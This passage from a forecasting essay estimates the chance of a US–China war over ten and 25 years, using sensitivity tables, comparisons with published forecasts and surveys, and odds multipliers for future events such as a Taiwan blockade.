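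Averaging the two opening figures directly would have given about 20% for the decade, but with half the weight on a rate that the nuclear-era record almost rules out. The corrected rates are closer together, although they aren't independent, because the quiet years since 1945 lowered two of them.

The average ranges from 3% to 16% over ten years and from 8% to 35% over 25, depending on the assumptions. For the low end, I assume that nuclear weapons cut Harvard's rate to a tenth, the US–China share is 20%, China has not overtaken the US, and AI adds no risk. For the high end, I assume that nuclear weapons only halve Harvard's rate, the Korean War counts as a great-power war, the share is 60%, China has overtaken the US, and AI adds four percentage points over ten years and eight over 25. These ranges aren't statistical confidence intervals, and someone who rejects the whole method could reasonably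 give an estimate outside them.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the worked estimate alone. The starting point is 7% over ten years.

| Changed assumption | New 10-year estimate |
|---|---|
| No nuclear correction to Harvard's rate | 16% |
| Preventive war over AI as likely as the worried forecaster thought (6.9%) | 13% |
| China is certainly at its peak, with the danger ending in 2030 | 12% |
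| China is certainly still rising, with the danger late | 4% |
| World wars included in the pair data | 11% |
| All weight on one of the three rates | 5% to 9% |
| No overtaking, or a definite overtaking | 6% or 8% |
| Kargil counted as a war between nuclear-armed rivals | 8% |
| Korea counted as a great-power war | 8% |
| US–China share of 20% or 60% | 6.5% or 7.5% |
| Harvard's rate of 2.5% a year instead of 4.5% | 6.4% |

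The length of Harvard's window had the largest effect on the raw conversion, but it hardly matters once the rate is lowered to reflect the nuclear-era record. Correcting individual Harvard cases would matter even less. Limited time is better spent on nuclear deterrence, AI and the timing of China's rise.

### Published forecasts

The closest published match is the Metaculus question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). It requires 1,000 battle deaths within a calendar year, which is slightly stricter than the definition used here. The forecast was 17% in June 2023, 9% in December 2024 and 15% in November 2025. At a constant rate, the November 2025 forecast is equivalent to about 16% over ten years, more than twice the worked estimate.

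Definitions can't explain that gap. The users may know something about Taiwan that historical rates don't reflect, or they may be reacting to news, since their forecast nearly halved and then mostly recovered within two and a half years. They also gave 15% for a war before 2050, which would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050, though only 60 people answered that question. Giving the platform's forecast a quarter of the weight would raise the ten-year estimate from 7% to about 9%.

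In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* (2023), conflict researcher Stephen Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about 30%, or about 1.3% a year. He counted any war with 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. If a US–China war accounts for 40% of that risk, its chance is about 5% in a decade, close to the worked estimate before accounting for AI. Clare had earlier estimated a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100, after allowing for the possibility that such wars have become rarer. He converts this to 22% by 2050, but a constant rate would give about 19%.

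80,000 Hours also reports a survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, in which the median estimate of the chance of US–China conflict within 20 years was 10%. Clare distrusts the survey because its report did not name the experts or specify exactly what would count as a conflict.

Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are higher than forecasts of a US–China war because China could invade without fighting the United States. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) stood at 15% for an invasion before 2028. A few months earlier, Metaculus showed 41% for an invasion before 2035. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was at 32% in May 2026. That market settles according to a Metaculus question, so it isn't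 independent evidence.

In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate the chance of a US–China war by multiplying the chance of an invasion by the chance that the United States intervenes. McGuire's figures are 25% for an invasion within ten years and 50% for intervention, which multiply to 12.5%. The forecasters he cites gave 37% and 62%, which give 23%. A direct forecast of 15% is consistent with 23% only if about a third of interventions stay below 1,000 deaths and there is no chance of a war starting in another way.

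Surveys by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, produce numbers that look much worse. The council surveyed strategists and forecasting specialists in November and December 2025 (*Global Foresight 2036*), and 40% of them expected another world war within ten years (*Welcome to 2036*, 2026). The previous year's survey also found 40%, and it defined a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers (Semafor, *Fears of global war grow among security experts*, 2025). The share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force rose to 70%, from 50% two years earlier (TaiwanPlus, *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*).

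These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every respondent put the chance of a world war at 45%, none of them might say they expect one, while at 55% all of them might. The 40% share could therefore come from an average probability well above or below 40%.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also asked experts how likely a crisis between China and Taiwan was in 2026, and they put the chance at 50% or more. A crisis can pass without any deaths, and the same experts gave 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios a chance of 50% or more.

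In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed roughly 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They asked how likely an AI arms race was to lead to "a direct military conflict between the two countries' armed forces" in the next decade or two. The question set no minimum number of deaths, so a small clash would count, but a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI would not. Across the survey's 18 risks, voters gave higher probabilities than researchers did. Neither group had special knowledge of war, so the answers are better evidence of public worry than of the risk itself.

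| Forecast | Date | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project for the Study of the 21st Century | 2015 | US–China conflict, threshold not stated | 20 years | 10% |
| Clare | 2022 | Major great-power war | By 2100 | 45% |
| Clare | 2023 | War among the US, China, Russia and India | Before 2050 | About 30% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | US–China conflict caused by an AI arms race | "A decade or two" | Voters more worried than AI researchers across all 18 risks |
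| Metaculus | November 2025 | US–China war | Before 2035 | 15% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2035 | 41% |
| McGuire and Ottinger | 2025 | US–China war after an invasion of Taiwan | 10 years | 12.5% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 32% |
| Atlantic Council | Late 2025 | World war | 10 years | 40% of respondents expect it |
| Atlantic Council | Late 2025 | Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force | By 2036 | 70% of respondents expect it |
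| CFR | For 2026 | China–Taiwan crisis | 1 year | At least 50% |

Individual warnings of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several, including one by Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser. In 2021 he warned of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 he again warned of one within two years. Both periods passed without an invasion.

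### What should move the estimate

Recent news points to less danger in the next two years. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). By October, American officials saw an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. officials see Chinese attack before 2028 as increasingly unlikely* (2026). One reason is a purge of China's generals. Volny's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* reports that only two working members remain on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Hobepappel's *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment* (2026) considers an attack unlikely even in 2028. Halving the estimated risk for 2027 and 2028 because of these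 judgements would lower the ten-year estimate by about 0.7 points. The effect is small because China can appoint new generals.

A forecaster can update the estimate for later events by multiplying the odds of war by how many times as likely the event would be if war were coming as if it were not. For example, a 7% chance of war is odds of 7 to 93. An event three times as likely if war were coming would raise the odds to 21 to 93, or about 18%. The multipliers below are judgements.

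| Event | Multiplier for the odds | New 10-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China blockades Taiwan or seizes one of its outlying islands | 5 | 27% |
| American and Chinese forces kill each other's personnel in a clash | 3 | 18% |
| China rebuilds its high command and rehearses a full landing | 1.5 | 10% |
| Either government calls the other's AI lead a threat to national survival | 1.5 | 10% |
| Taiwan's ruling party wins a fourth presidential term in a row in 2028 | 1.25 | 9% |
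| Taiwan elects a president Beijing will talk to, and talks resume | 0.7 | 5% |

The election matters because American officials think a fourth win could convince Beijing that voters will never choose a government friendlier to unification, according to OBOZ.UA's *У США оцінили, чи піде Китай на вторгнення на Тайвань у 2027*, which cites the same Reuters report. A verified agreement limiting AI would remove most of the half-point for preventive war. Another year of peace should lower the ten-year estimate by less than a tenth of a point.

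Changes in American support for Taiwan are harder to score. Trump has not approved an arms package worth about $14 billion and has called it a possible bargaining tool. FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes growing confusion about American commitments since the May summit but warns against reading too much into passing events. Weaker support makes an invasion more likely but American intervention less likely. If the chance of intervention fell by half, the chance of an invasion would have to double for the risk of a US–China war to stay the same.

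Forecasting sites have so far been little help with such adjustments. In a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *US-China war before 2035?*, 22 people put the chance of war at 5% whether or not the United States pledged to defend Taiwan with nuclear weapons. If both answers were right, the overall chance would also be 5%, but the forecast on the main question was 15% that month.
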